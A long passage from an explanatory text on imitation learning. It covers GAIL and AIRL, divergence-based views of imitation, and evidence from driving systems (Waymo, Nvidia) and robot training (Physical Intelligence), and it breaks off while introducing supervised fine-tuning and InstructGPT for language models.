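Ho and Ermon arrived at the classifier by working out which policy results from running maximum causal entropy IRL and then optimising the reward it finds. They allowed the reward to be any function of state and action, and added a penalty ψ(r) that discourages some rewards more than others. IRL then looks for the reward r that maximises

V(expert) − [largest V(π) + H(π) over all policies] − ψ(r)

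Both values are calculated under r, and H(π) is the causal entropy, the randomness of the policy's own choices.

This is a game like Syed and Schapire's. IRL settles the reward first, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy. Here too, the order of play doesn't change the result, so a program can look for the policy directly by minimising

[largest V(expert) − V(π) − ψ(r) over all rewards] − H(π)

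The bracket measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. It is the largest shortfall under any reward, after subtracting the penalty for using that reward. IRL followed by reinforcement learning is therefore an indirect way of matching occupancy measures, and ψ determines how to measure the mismatch.

Different penalties give different methods. If ψ allows only weighted sums of chosen features, the result is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching or Syed and Schapire's game, depending on which weights it allows. Neither can imitate the expert exactly unless the features are well chosen. With no penalty, the learner has to match every entry exactly. That is useless in practice because a few recordings leave most pairs with a count of zero, and the learner would have to avoid all of them.

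Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that allows any positive reward but depends on the expert's data. The mismatch then becomes, apart from a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It depends on how well the best possible classifier can separate samples from the two. Let D(s, a) be the probability that the classifier gives to a pair having come from the expert. (Ho and Ermon had D the other way round, but most later papers use this version.) The policy minimises, and the classifier maximises,

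average of log D(s, a) over the expert's pairs + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the learner's pairs − λH(π)

where λ sets how strongly to encourage randomness. The same contest underlies generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

### The training loop

GAIL alternates between small updates to the classifier and to the policy:

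1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the classifier slightly, so that it better separates these pairs from the demonstrations.
3. Give each recorded pair the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is higher the more the pair looks like the expert's.
4. Adjust the policy slightly to increase its total reward.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

A perfectly trained classifier would output

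D(s, a) = ρ(expert) / (ρ(expert) + ρ(learner))

for each pair. If the expert steers right behind slow traffic three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the learner does it three times as often as the expert, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The policy therefore moves towards whatever it has been doing too rarely. Because it maximises the total over a trajectory, it also gains from actions that bring it back to the expert's states after a mistake. Behavioural cloning gives no such incentive.

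Abbeel and Ng's loop solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for each guess at the reward, whereas GAIL takes one policy step and then updates the classifier. Ho and Ermon limited the size of each policy step because the reward comes from a limited sample, and a large step could change the policy too much in response to noise in that sample.

### A few demonstrations and millions of steps

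Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on each task's reward, which the learners never received. Each demonstration consisted of about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows average scores on the five walking and running tasks with the smallest number of demonstrations tested.

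| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 3,719 on HalfCheetah and 3,384 on Hopper, but only 1,599 on Walker, where GAIL scored 6,832. The exception was Reacher, in which a simple arm reaches for a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 there and GAIL scored −67, worse than the −43 of a policy that acts at random.

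Four demonstrations contain about 200 of the expert's actions. To learn from them, GAIL took 25 million steps of its own on HalfCheetah and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon reported that training the experts from the true reward took a comparable amount of practice. GAIL therefore removes the need to write a reward but not the need for practice. Ho and Ermon suggested shortening the practice by starting from a cloned policy.

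### The reward disappears when the learner succeeds

When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the classifier can't tell them apart, so its best output is 0.5 for every pair (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The reward is then 0.69 everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. If training stops earlier, the classifier reflects whatever differences remain between the expert and that learner. Neither classifier would help a car that met roadworks the expert had never seen.

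Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would survive training, so they restricted the form of the classifier. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), it must have the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the learner's probability of taking the action, which the program already has, so only f has to be learned. When the learner's policy matches the expert's, D is still 0.5, but now this means that exp(f) equals the expert's probability of the action. So f is the log of that probability, which is Rawat and Rust's example of a reward that merely records habits.

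To avoid this, AIRL splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that depends on how this particular environment works. That leaves g, which depends only on the state, to represent the goal. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and the states are sufficiently connected.

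They tested this by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a small maze, a wall forced the agent to go around it on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. When its reward could also depend on the action, the new policy headed for the old path, which was now blocked.

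In a second test, they trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. Training on the true reward in the same body gave 315, so the recovered reward only partly captured the goal. The original GAIL policy scored −59, but without retraining in the new body. An earlier adversarial IRL method, a fairer comparison because it included retraining, scored about −44, but it had also performed badly on the undamaged ant.

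A reward that depends only on the state can't directly penalise actions such as harsh steering unless their effects show up in the state. On HalfCheetah, with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 892, against 1,840 when the reward could also depend on the action.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists GAIL under imitation and AIRL under IRL. This fits their outputs, since GAIL produces only a policy, while AIRL also recovers a reward function.

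### When the classifier gives a bad signal

A reward that changes throughout training can make the policy unstable. The formula −log(1 − D) makes this worse because it rises without limit as D approaches 1. At D = 0.99 the reward is 4.6, and a small change in D has ten times the effect that it has at D = 0.9. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that a classifier that becomes overconfident early on can give poor behaviour a huge reward, and the policy then makes a large update in the wrong direction. One remedy they report is to cap the reward. Another, D2-Imitation, trains the classifier once at the start and then leaves it fixed. New behaviour gets a reward of 1 if the classifier rates it as sufficiently expert-like, and 0 otherwise.

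The classifier can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with skill. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) used GAIL to train a policy to play Klask, a table game in which players move pegs to hit a ball. Training was stable, and the classifier was right only 55 to 60 percent of the time. Its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that guessing would give. By these measures the learner was nearly indistinguishable from the expert, but it played badly. The researchers had sometimes frozen the classifier to keep it balanced with the policy, which partly explains its low accuracy. They also suspect that the classifier may have told learner from expert just by the size of their actions.

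Still, when the researchers varied the distance between the peg and the ball, the classifier rated closer positions as more expert-like. The hand-written reward used to train the expert included a term for this distance. A classifier that fails as a reward may therefore still help a designer find features to use in one.

*PDM* (2026) addresses overfitting in classifiers used to train legged robots. Some randomness in the learner's behaviour prevented overfitting, but too much made the reward less informative. The researchers trained two policies against the same classifier, one to follow the recorded movements and one to carry out other tasks. The second policy gave the classifier harder examples to separate, and on real robots it performed a range of tasks while keeping the recorded style of movement. The demonstrations specified how the robot should move, but only part of what it should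 do.

### One family of objectives

Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation both reduce a measure of difference between the expert and the learner, though they look very different as programs. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, wrote the main methods in this form. Most of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions, p and q, by averaging log(p/q) over samples from p.

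| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | KL(expert, learner) between actions, in the expert's states |
| DAgger | The same, in states collected from successive policies |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures |
| AIRL | KL(learner, expert) between occupancy measures |
| FAIRL, a variant of AIRL | KL(expert, learner) between occupancy measures |

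The order of the two distributions matters. KL(expert, learner) is large if the learner neglects something the expert does, so minimising it pushes the learner to cover all of the expert's behaviour. Minimising KL(learner, expert) instead pushes the learner to settle on one of the expert's ways of acting, because this divergence is large if the learner does something the expert never does. Suppose half the demonstrations pass a tree on the left and half on the right, and the policy can output only a single bell curve of steering angles. Covering both directions centres the curve on the tree. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, found that cloning and GAIL often blend distinct behaviours in this way, and recommended KL(learner, expert) for such tasks.

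Adversarial methods use a different divergence from cloning and also match the states that the learner reaches. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to find out which difference explains the adversarial methods' better scores. FAIRL uses the same divergence as cloning but applies it to the whole occupancy measure. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. Results on three other tasks followed the same pattern, so matching the states explains most of the gain. The experiment does not test Ke and colleagues' recommendation, which concerns experts who act in several distinct ways.

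The researchers followed the usual procedure for adversarial methods and kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which makes cloning unusually hard. The scores therefore measure how each method performs with about 200 recorded actions, not how cloning performs with complete recordings.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also matched state distributions without anyone demonstrating the task. As an example of the desired result, they wrote a short program that drew lines and points in space, then trained a simulated arm to spend its time where the drawing was. The arm learned to trace curves and push an object, but it was far worse at pushing than an arm trained on the task's own reward.

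*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) organises the same methods by the test functions the judge can choose from. A test function gives a number to each state and action, and the judge looks for the one on which expert and learner differ most. A feature is one such function, and GAIL's classifier plays a similar part. If the test functions include the true reward, a learner that matches the expert on all of them performs as well as the expert.

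The method's guarantee depends on where the judge compares the learner with the expert. In the table, ε is the average mismatch per step that the judge can still detect, H is the number of steps, and μ is again how much harm one mistake can do if the expert takes over afterwards.

| What the judge compares | What it requires | Largest loss, up to a constant | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along the learner's and the expert's trajectories | Practice | εH | Feature matching, GAIL |
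| Long-run values of actions in the expert's states | Recordings only | εH² | Behavioural cloning |
| Long-run values of actions in the learner's states | Practice and an expert to ask | μεH | DAgger |

In the earlier example, a policy makes an irreversible mistake at the first of 100 steps in one run out of ten. If that mistake is driving off a cliff, a judge that compares only actions in the expert's states still measures an average mismatch of 0.1 percent. A judge given the learner's trajectories measures the full size of the failure, because the learner is at the foot of the cliff in about 10 percent of all steps. The εH² bound for cloning is a worst case based on errors per step, and Foster and colleagues later showed that log loss can avoid it under the conditions described earlier.

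The stronger guarantee requires a harder search. Swamy and colleagues imagine a task in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With five actions and 20 steps, a learner that matches whole trajectories must search 5²⁰ possibilities, about 95 trillion, while one that copies the expert's choice at each step makes only 20 separate choices among five actions.

The choice of test functions can also put a designer's knowledge back into the method. In a simulated forest, Swamy and colleagues had an expert fly a drone around trees, sometimes passing on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger learned the average direction and crashed, even though it could query the expert about states its own policy reached. Training against a judge whose test functions scored swerving, regardless of direction, produced a policy that got through, but someone had to know beforehand that the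 drone needed to swerve and could go either way.

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) trains a learner on its own behaviour using both a classifier's reward and a direct comparison with a teacher's actions. The comparison indicates which action the learner should take now, while the classifier's reward also reflects where the learner's actions lead.

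## When copying is enough: test problems, cars and robots

Copying needs only recordings, while an agent that uses a reward, whether inferred or written, also needs a good model of the environment or a great deal of practice. In a 2013 paper subtitled "Is It Worth Estimating a Reward Function?", Piot and colleagues' theory suggested that it isn't, but their experiments suggested that it depends on the form of the expert's reward.

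### Bounds that favour copying

Piot and colleagues compared copying with SCIRL, an IRL method they had published a year earlier. SCIRL avoids the repeated rounds of reinforcement learning in Abbeel and Ng's method. For each state and action, it estimates the feature totals that would follow if the expert took over after that action. It then finds weights under which the expert's recorded action scores higher than the alternatives. To get the inferred reward, it applies the same weights to the features of a single step.

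For copying, let ε be the share of the expert's steps at which the copy would choose a different action, and r the size of the largest possible reward or penalty. Piot and colleagues proved that

V(expert) − V(copy) ≤ 2rε / (1 − γ)²

This is the quadratic growth of compounding error again, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, every policy's value lies between −100r and 100r, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 200r. The bound already reaches this maximum when ε is 1 percent.

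The bound for SCIRL is

V(best policy) − V(expert) ≤ C / (1 − γ) · [ 2rε / (1 − γ) + e ]

Here both values and r refer to the inferred reward, and e measures the error in the estimated feature totals. C is at least 1 and grows if the best policy for the inferred reward visits states where the expert rarely goes. If C is 1 and e is 0, the right-hand side is the same as for copying. Otherwise it is larger, so Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds error.

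However, both results are upper limits, and a looser limit doesn't mean a larger loss in practice. The first limits how much the copy loses under the expert's true reward, while the second limits how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the inferred reward. A reward of zero everywhere would make that shortfall zero, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

### A hundred random problems

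Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action could lead to between two and five next states. A program that calculated the best policy for a chosen reward served as the expert. In each test, the learner received one recording of 50 to 500 steps. They repeated the test with 100 different recordings for every problem and length, and measured what fraction of the expert's value the learner lost.

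They tested copying against SCIRL and a second IRL method, which also received 50 short recordings of random behaviour. Both IRL methods could plan with exact knowledge of where each action might lead. They ran the comparison with three kinds of reward.

They then made 50 variants of each problem's environment, in which each action could still lead to the same states as before, but with different probabilities. As a benchmark, they ran the original expert's policy unaltered in each variant to show how well a perfect copy would do.

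| Expert's reward | Original environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| A random number for every state and action | Copying did better as the recordings got longer | A perfect copy lost little, and copying remained the better choice |
| Zero for all but at most one in 50 state-action pairs | IRL improved, while copying got slightly worse and struggled with short recordings | With enough data, IRL beat a perfect copy |
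| A random number for every state, whatever the action | IRL did better than copying | IRL beat a perfect copy with less data |

Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the expert has to look ahead. If every action has its own immediate reward, the best choice depends mostly on that reward. A wrong choice does little harm, because the next state offers similar rewards, but IRL has to estimate hundreds of separate numbers. If rewards are sparse, one wrong turn can take the agent away from the few places that have them. If rewards depend only on the state, an action matters only for where it leads, so staying on a good path is essential. Both kinds of reward are also simpler and so easier to infer.

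The same reasoning explains the results in the changed environments. New probabilities hardly affect an expert that chooses by immediate reward, but they can ruin a plan that depends on reaching a distant state. Even a perfect copy did worse than IRL, so more recordings from the original environment would not have helped. The adversarial IRL test in the altered maze had a similar result, also with a reward that depended only on the state.

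These were small problems with optimal experts, and the IRL methods were given their knowledge of the environment. Piot and colleagues had no proof of why the shape of the reward matters. Still, most steps in driving are uneventful and a few matter a great deal, so their explanation suggests that copying should do well in ordinary traffic and that a learned reward should help most near a collision.

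### Adding a penalty for crashing

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at the robotaxi company Waymo tested this idea with a written reward instead of an inferred one. They cut more than 100,000 miles of driving, recorded by a fleet in San Francisco, into ten-second scenes and used 6.4 million of them for training. To find difficult ones, they trained a classifier to predict which scenes would make one of Waymo's planning programs crash or nearly crash in simulation.

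Their reward has two parts, with distances in metres:

collision reward = min(distance to the nearest vehicle − 1, 0)

off-road reward = −1 − (distance beyond the road edge), limited to between −2 and 0

The distance beyond the edge is negative while the car is on the road. A car half a metre from another vehicle gets −0.5, and one more than a metre from every vehicle and from the edge gets 0. The reward does not include speed, lanes, traffic lights, comfort or reaching the destination.

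Training increases the sum of this reward and a measure of agreement with the human driver:

return + λ · log(probability of the recorded actions)

where λ sets the weight on imitation. In situations like those in the recordings, both terms guide the policy. Elsewhere, mostly the reward does.

Lu and colleagues compared this combination with each of the two methods it combines and with MGAIL, a version of GAIL that uses a model of how the car moves. The table shows results for the policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes, which gave the best results for every method. A run counts as a failure if the car collides with something or leaves the road at any point in the ten seconds.

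| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38 percent less often than adversarial imitation and 55 percent less often than cloning. Across all scenes, adversarial imitation did slightly better than the combination. The combined policy also covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made the driving worse.

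The policy trained on the reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and, in one example, slowed down in a junction until another vehicle hit it from behind. The two penalties fall far short of defining good driving, but they worked when combined with imitation because the recordings supplied everything else. A designer who can't write a reward for driving well can still penalise the few outcomes that must not happen and leave ordinary driving to the demonstrations. This avoids much of the difficulty that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards, which had to describe the whole task. Somebody still has to choose λ.

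The study also shows how much the choice of demonstrations matters. Cloning trained on all 6.4 million scenes failed in 9.74 percent of the hardest ones. Cloning trained on only 400,000 difficult scenes failed in 5.79 percent of those, a bigger improvement than came from adding the reward afterwards. Narrowing the training set further, to the 40,000 hardest scenes, raised the failure rate to 7.66 percent.

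Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the adversarial policy and 40 of the combined one by type. The adversarial policy clipped another object 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined policy. They suggest that pure imitation doesn't specifically discourage a slight scrape during otherwise realistic driving. Other vehicles hit the combined policy's car more often, 15 times compared with 6. In this simulator the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and don't react, so traffic that would have braked in reality may hit a car that waits where the human drove on.

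None of these policies was close to roadworthy. A failure in 2.81 percent of ten-second scenes is about one every six minutes.

### Driving systems since then

Training now usually begins with imitation, followed by correction. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "post-training" for any refinement after the initial imitation stage, typically to make a policy safer, more comfortable or better at recovering from its own errors. The imitation stage has also become much larger. According to *ReactBench-AD* (2026), Nvidia trained its driving model Alpamayo 1.5 mainly on 80,000 hours (about nine years) of recorded driving, and Alpamayo 2 on roughly 115,000 hours.

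A car that imitates human driving more closely can drive worse. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by training it in simulated reconstructions of real scenes. Among the variants trained only on recordings, the one trained longest matched the human's path most closely but also caused the most at-fault failures. Once the car has left the human's path, the recording describes a different position at a different moment in the traffic. In those states, the final method therefore uses the recording only for the car's sideways position in its lane.

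*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports the effect of training a driving policy with a reward after imitation. In closed-loop simulation, where the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, reinforcement learning cut the share of runs in which the car left the road from 24 to 12 percent. But progress along the route fell from 54 to 48 percent, and close encounters of all kinds, including those that were not the car's fault, rose modestly. Waymo's researchers had found the same trade-off between safety and progress four years earlier.

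The added reward can itself also be wrong. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) trained an earlier model in Nvidia's series that plans a path and explains its reasoning in words. When the researchers rewarded only the quality of the explanations, the explanations improved, but the planned paths moved further from the recorded ones and agreed less with the stated reasoning. The full method also rewards the path and its consistency with the explanation.

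Human drivers can correct a driving model after its release by taking over from it. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) collected such takeovers. On five kinds of difficult scene in simulation, the original model succeeded 70.9 percent of the time. Training it to imitate the takeovers raised this to 75.3 percent, and a method designed to allow for imperfect takeovers reached 81.6 percent. In one scene, the original model braked too gently and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder and then drove on. Takeovers show how to get out of trouble, which ordinary recordings rarely do, but a person who takes over late may not show the best way to avoid it.

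Waymo gives the fullest public account of a system that carries passengers without a driver. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company used to rely heavily on good manual driving to train its software, and that its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Training runs in two loops. In the first, the driving model practises in simulation and learns from rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning). In the second, a separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving on the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains on them as examples and tests the result in simulation.

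The demonstrations in the second loop are therefore partly synthetic, and much of the judgement about which behaviour is worth learning comes from the Critic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the Critic's criteria, including safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth progress through turns and comfortable braking. Abbeel and Ng could name similar aims but not how to weigh them against each other, and Waymo does not explain how it weighs its criteria.

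On the road, another program checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks it if it breaks a limit or risks a collision. The 2022 penalties serve the same purpose during training by making bad actions less likely, but this check can stop one that training failed to remove.

Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers in well over 100 million miles. The figure describes the whole system, including sensors, maps and checks, so it doesn't show how much imitation or reinforcement learning contributed.

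Practising against a reward also requires a realistic simulator. *PerlAD* (2026) builds one from recorded data without generating camera images. It avoids the problem of traffic that can't react by using a learned model to predict how other road users would respond to the car's plan. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can start from a real event and continue it with generated camera and laser images, for instance when a vehicle comes the wrong way down the road. Raquel Urtasun, who runs the driving company Waabi, argues in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that developers should have to prove their simulators are realistic. Waabi's simulator scored 99.7 percent on the company's own test of realism.

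### A robot that copies its better attempts

A robot in a workshop can practise on real objects, because a dropped cup or a badly folded shirt does little harm. Many general-purpose robot policies are now vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains one of these models.

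The model starts from Gemma 3, a network with 4 billion parameters already trained on images and text. Given an instruction such as "make me an espresso", it first predicts the next subtask, perhaps "pick up the coffee cup". A second network with 860 million parameters then generates a chunk of movements, with 50 joint and gripper commands per second. This second network works much like a diffusion policy, so it can represent several distinct ways of doing something without averaging them.

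The robots first learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several types of robot. Operators then demonstrate the particular task by remote control. Up to this point the policy is mostly a copy of people's movements. Amin and colleagues improve it with a method they call RECAP:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and during some attempts an operator takes control to correct mistakes.
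2. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.
3. The program labels each recorded action positive or negative, depending on whether it brought the robot closer to finishing than the network had predicted.
4. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.
5. When the robot works, the program sets this input to "positive".

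These labels are based on a reward that subtracts one point for every step and a large number of points if the robot fails. Suppose the network predicts that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot is then 50 steps ahead of the first prediction, which counts in favour of the actions it took. If the second prediction is 580, the robot is 30 steps behind. The program labels actions by comparing these amounts with a threshold for each task, but it always labels an operator's corrections positive.

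RECAP's last training stage is still copying, since the policy learns to predict recorded actions. The reward only determines which actions it should reproduce when performing a task. This also lets the robot learn from failed attempts, which can contain useful movements. Amin and colleagues gave the same data to two more conventional reinforcement learning methods, and both did much worse at folding T-shirts and shorts.

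Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut failures by about half in making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. Success rates exceeded 90 percent on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

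By contrast, on the easier task of folding T-shirts and shorts, the demonstrations alone brought success close to its maximum, and practice mainly made the robot faster. Copying would have been nearly enough for someone who only needed the clothes folded.

Corrections played a smaller role than DAgger's theory might suggest. Taking over a moving robot is disruptive, and Amin and colleagues found that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve fine points such as overall speed. The researchers used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not have found. The robots folding T-shirts and shorts improved their hourly output by 50 percent over two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections.

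Practice can also remove a specific fault. In one test, a robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the policy trained on demonstrations often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The researchers relied on people to recognise a well-folded shirt instead of writing a formula for one.

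### Faster than the people who taught it

Later work by the company shows that practice is especially good at removing slowness copied from the demonstrators. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) covers tasks in which the last millimetre is the hard part, such as fitting a tiny screw or plugging in a cable. The large model stays fixed and proposes a movement, which a small network then adjusts. Training discourages large adjustments unless they improve on the proposal.

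The robot needed 15 minutes of practice at inserting an Ethernet cable, within a two-hour session. Its median attempt then took 66 steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for people operating the robot remotely. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the data. Operating a robot by remote control is awkward, and a policy that copies the recordings is not trained to work faster than the operators did.

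In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) then returned to copying on a larger scale. They trained one model with about 5 billion parameters on demonstrations, failed attempts and the runs of robots that had practised with RECAP. People graded attempts from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the segments that contained mistakes, and the data also included each attempt's duration. When the model controls a robot, it receives a request for quality 5, no mistakes and a time near the fast end of the recorded range.

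Without further training on each task, π0.7 matched specialised models that had been trained through practice to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. It was also faster than those models at building boxes and folding varied laundry. Its performance fell on all of these tasks when the researchers left out either the grades and other labels or the robots' own attempts.

So a policy trained by copying can match one trained by trial and error, if the recordings include the results of trial and error and someone has marked which attempts were good. π0.7 needed no new reward function, but its training data depended on the earlier robots' rewards and on the graders' judgement. The company ran these tests itself, on its own robots.

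### Conditions for relying on a copy

The 2022 Waymo policy and π∗0.6 used rewards that their designers based on easily recognised outcomes, such as a car too close to another vehicle or a finished box, rather than inferring them from demonstrations. When such an outcome covers what the demonstrations lack, specifying it takes less work than inferring a complete reward. Inferring a reward makes more sense when people can't describe what matters but show it in their choices, as taxi drivers do in their routes, and when a good model is available for planning with that reward.

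Copying can also save computation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that the expert is often a program that solves a problem well but too slowly for live use. A network that copies it can answer quickly and may handle larger problems than the program can. If unfamiliar cases come up, the designer can label them by running the program, which is far easier than asking a human driver for thousands more labels.

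Coverage means having demonstrations of the situations in which the policy will operate. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from Weave, a company whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's general training cut repeated missed grasps by 42 percent and human interventions by half. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a test programme upload recordings and fine-tune its models for their own robots.

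The instructions need variety too. In π0.7's training data, robots clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a separate container. Ai and colleagues told the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the container, because a model that has seen only one response to a scene often ignores the instruction and repeats that response. π0.7 did much better at this than the company's earlier models, which the researchers attribute to it relying more on language. More recordings of ordinary table-clearing would probably not have helped, because they would all have shown the same sorting.

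A stable environment reduces the need for a reward, since the expert's choices remain good. How much a change harms a copied policy depends on the task. In the random problems, altered probabilities hardly mattered when each action had its own immediate reward, but mattered a great deal when success depended on reaching particular states. If the environment does change, a designer can collect new demonstrations or use a reward to find a new policy. A warehouse can easily collect new demonstrations when it introduces a new type of packaging, but there is no time to do so when a car meets an unexpected obstacle at speed.

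Longer tasks give a policy more chances to go wrong, though length matters less if the policy can recover. Assembling a box took the π∗0.6 robots up to ten minutes, or about 30,000 sets of motor commands. After the first round of practice, with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections, hourly output fell. It doubled only after a second round of the same size, whereas output on the shorter laundry task rose steadily. Most of the remaining box-assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time. A warehouse shift is much longer, but it consists of separate orders, so a mistake in one needn't affect the next.

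The harm done by rare failures can matter more than the other conditions. Ultra, another customer, used a model fine-tuned on demonstrations to run a robot that packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's staff step in remotely when the robot gets stuck, and these interventions become training data, so an occasional failure is tolerable and even useful. The same rate would be unacceptable in a car with nobody at the wheel, where a remote operator may have less than a second to prevent a collision.

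## Demonstrations in the training of language models

Practice is easier to arrange for a language model than for a car or a robot. A bad answer written during training harms nobody, so the model can practise as often as its developers can afford. It also doesn't need a simulator, because the immediate effect of adding a word is always that the text becomes one word longer. However, someone still has to specify which answers are good.

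### Copying one token at a time

The terms of imitation learning also apply to language models. The state is the user's request (the prompt) plus whatever the model has already written in reply. The action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The model is the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next token. A demonstration is an expert's written response to a prompt. The highway simulator offered five actions, while Meta's Llama 3 model selects from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

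The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model to make the expert's responses as probable as possible, by minimising

loss = sum over all tokens in the expert's responses of log(1 / π(next token | text so far))

This is the log loss from behavioural cloning, with tokens in place of steering directions. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 50, 90 and 80 percent, the whole answer has a probability of 36 percent and adds 1.02 to the loss.

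Developers use the same loss in pretraining, the earlier stage, which for Llama 3 covered more than 15 trillion tokens of text from across the internet. During pretraining the model copies whoever happened to write the text, whereas during SFT it copies people, or sometimes a stronger model, whom the developers chose because they answer requests well.

SFT has the same weaknesses as other forms of behavioural cloning. In use, the model continues from its own text instead of the expert's, so errors can compound. The loss is also the same for a wrong digit in a dose of medicine as for a harmless synonym if the model gave the expert's token the same probability in both cases.

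### What rankings added to demonstrations

The best-known early use of demonstrations to make a language model follow instructions is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue internet text and often ignored what users asked for. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

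1. The contractors wrote responses to prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. SFT on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations produced a first policy.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' own responses. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a score that predicted the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to raise this score on 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model.

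The reward model treats the difference between two responses' scores as the log odds that a contractor prefers the first. A response that scores 2.2 higher than another should therefore be preferred about nine times out of ten.

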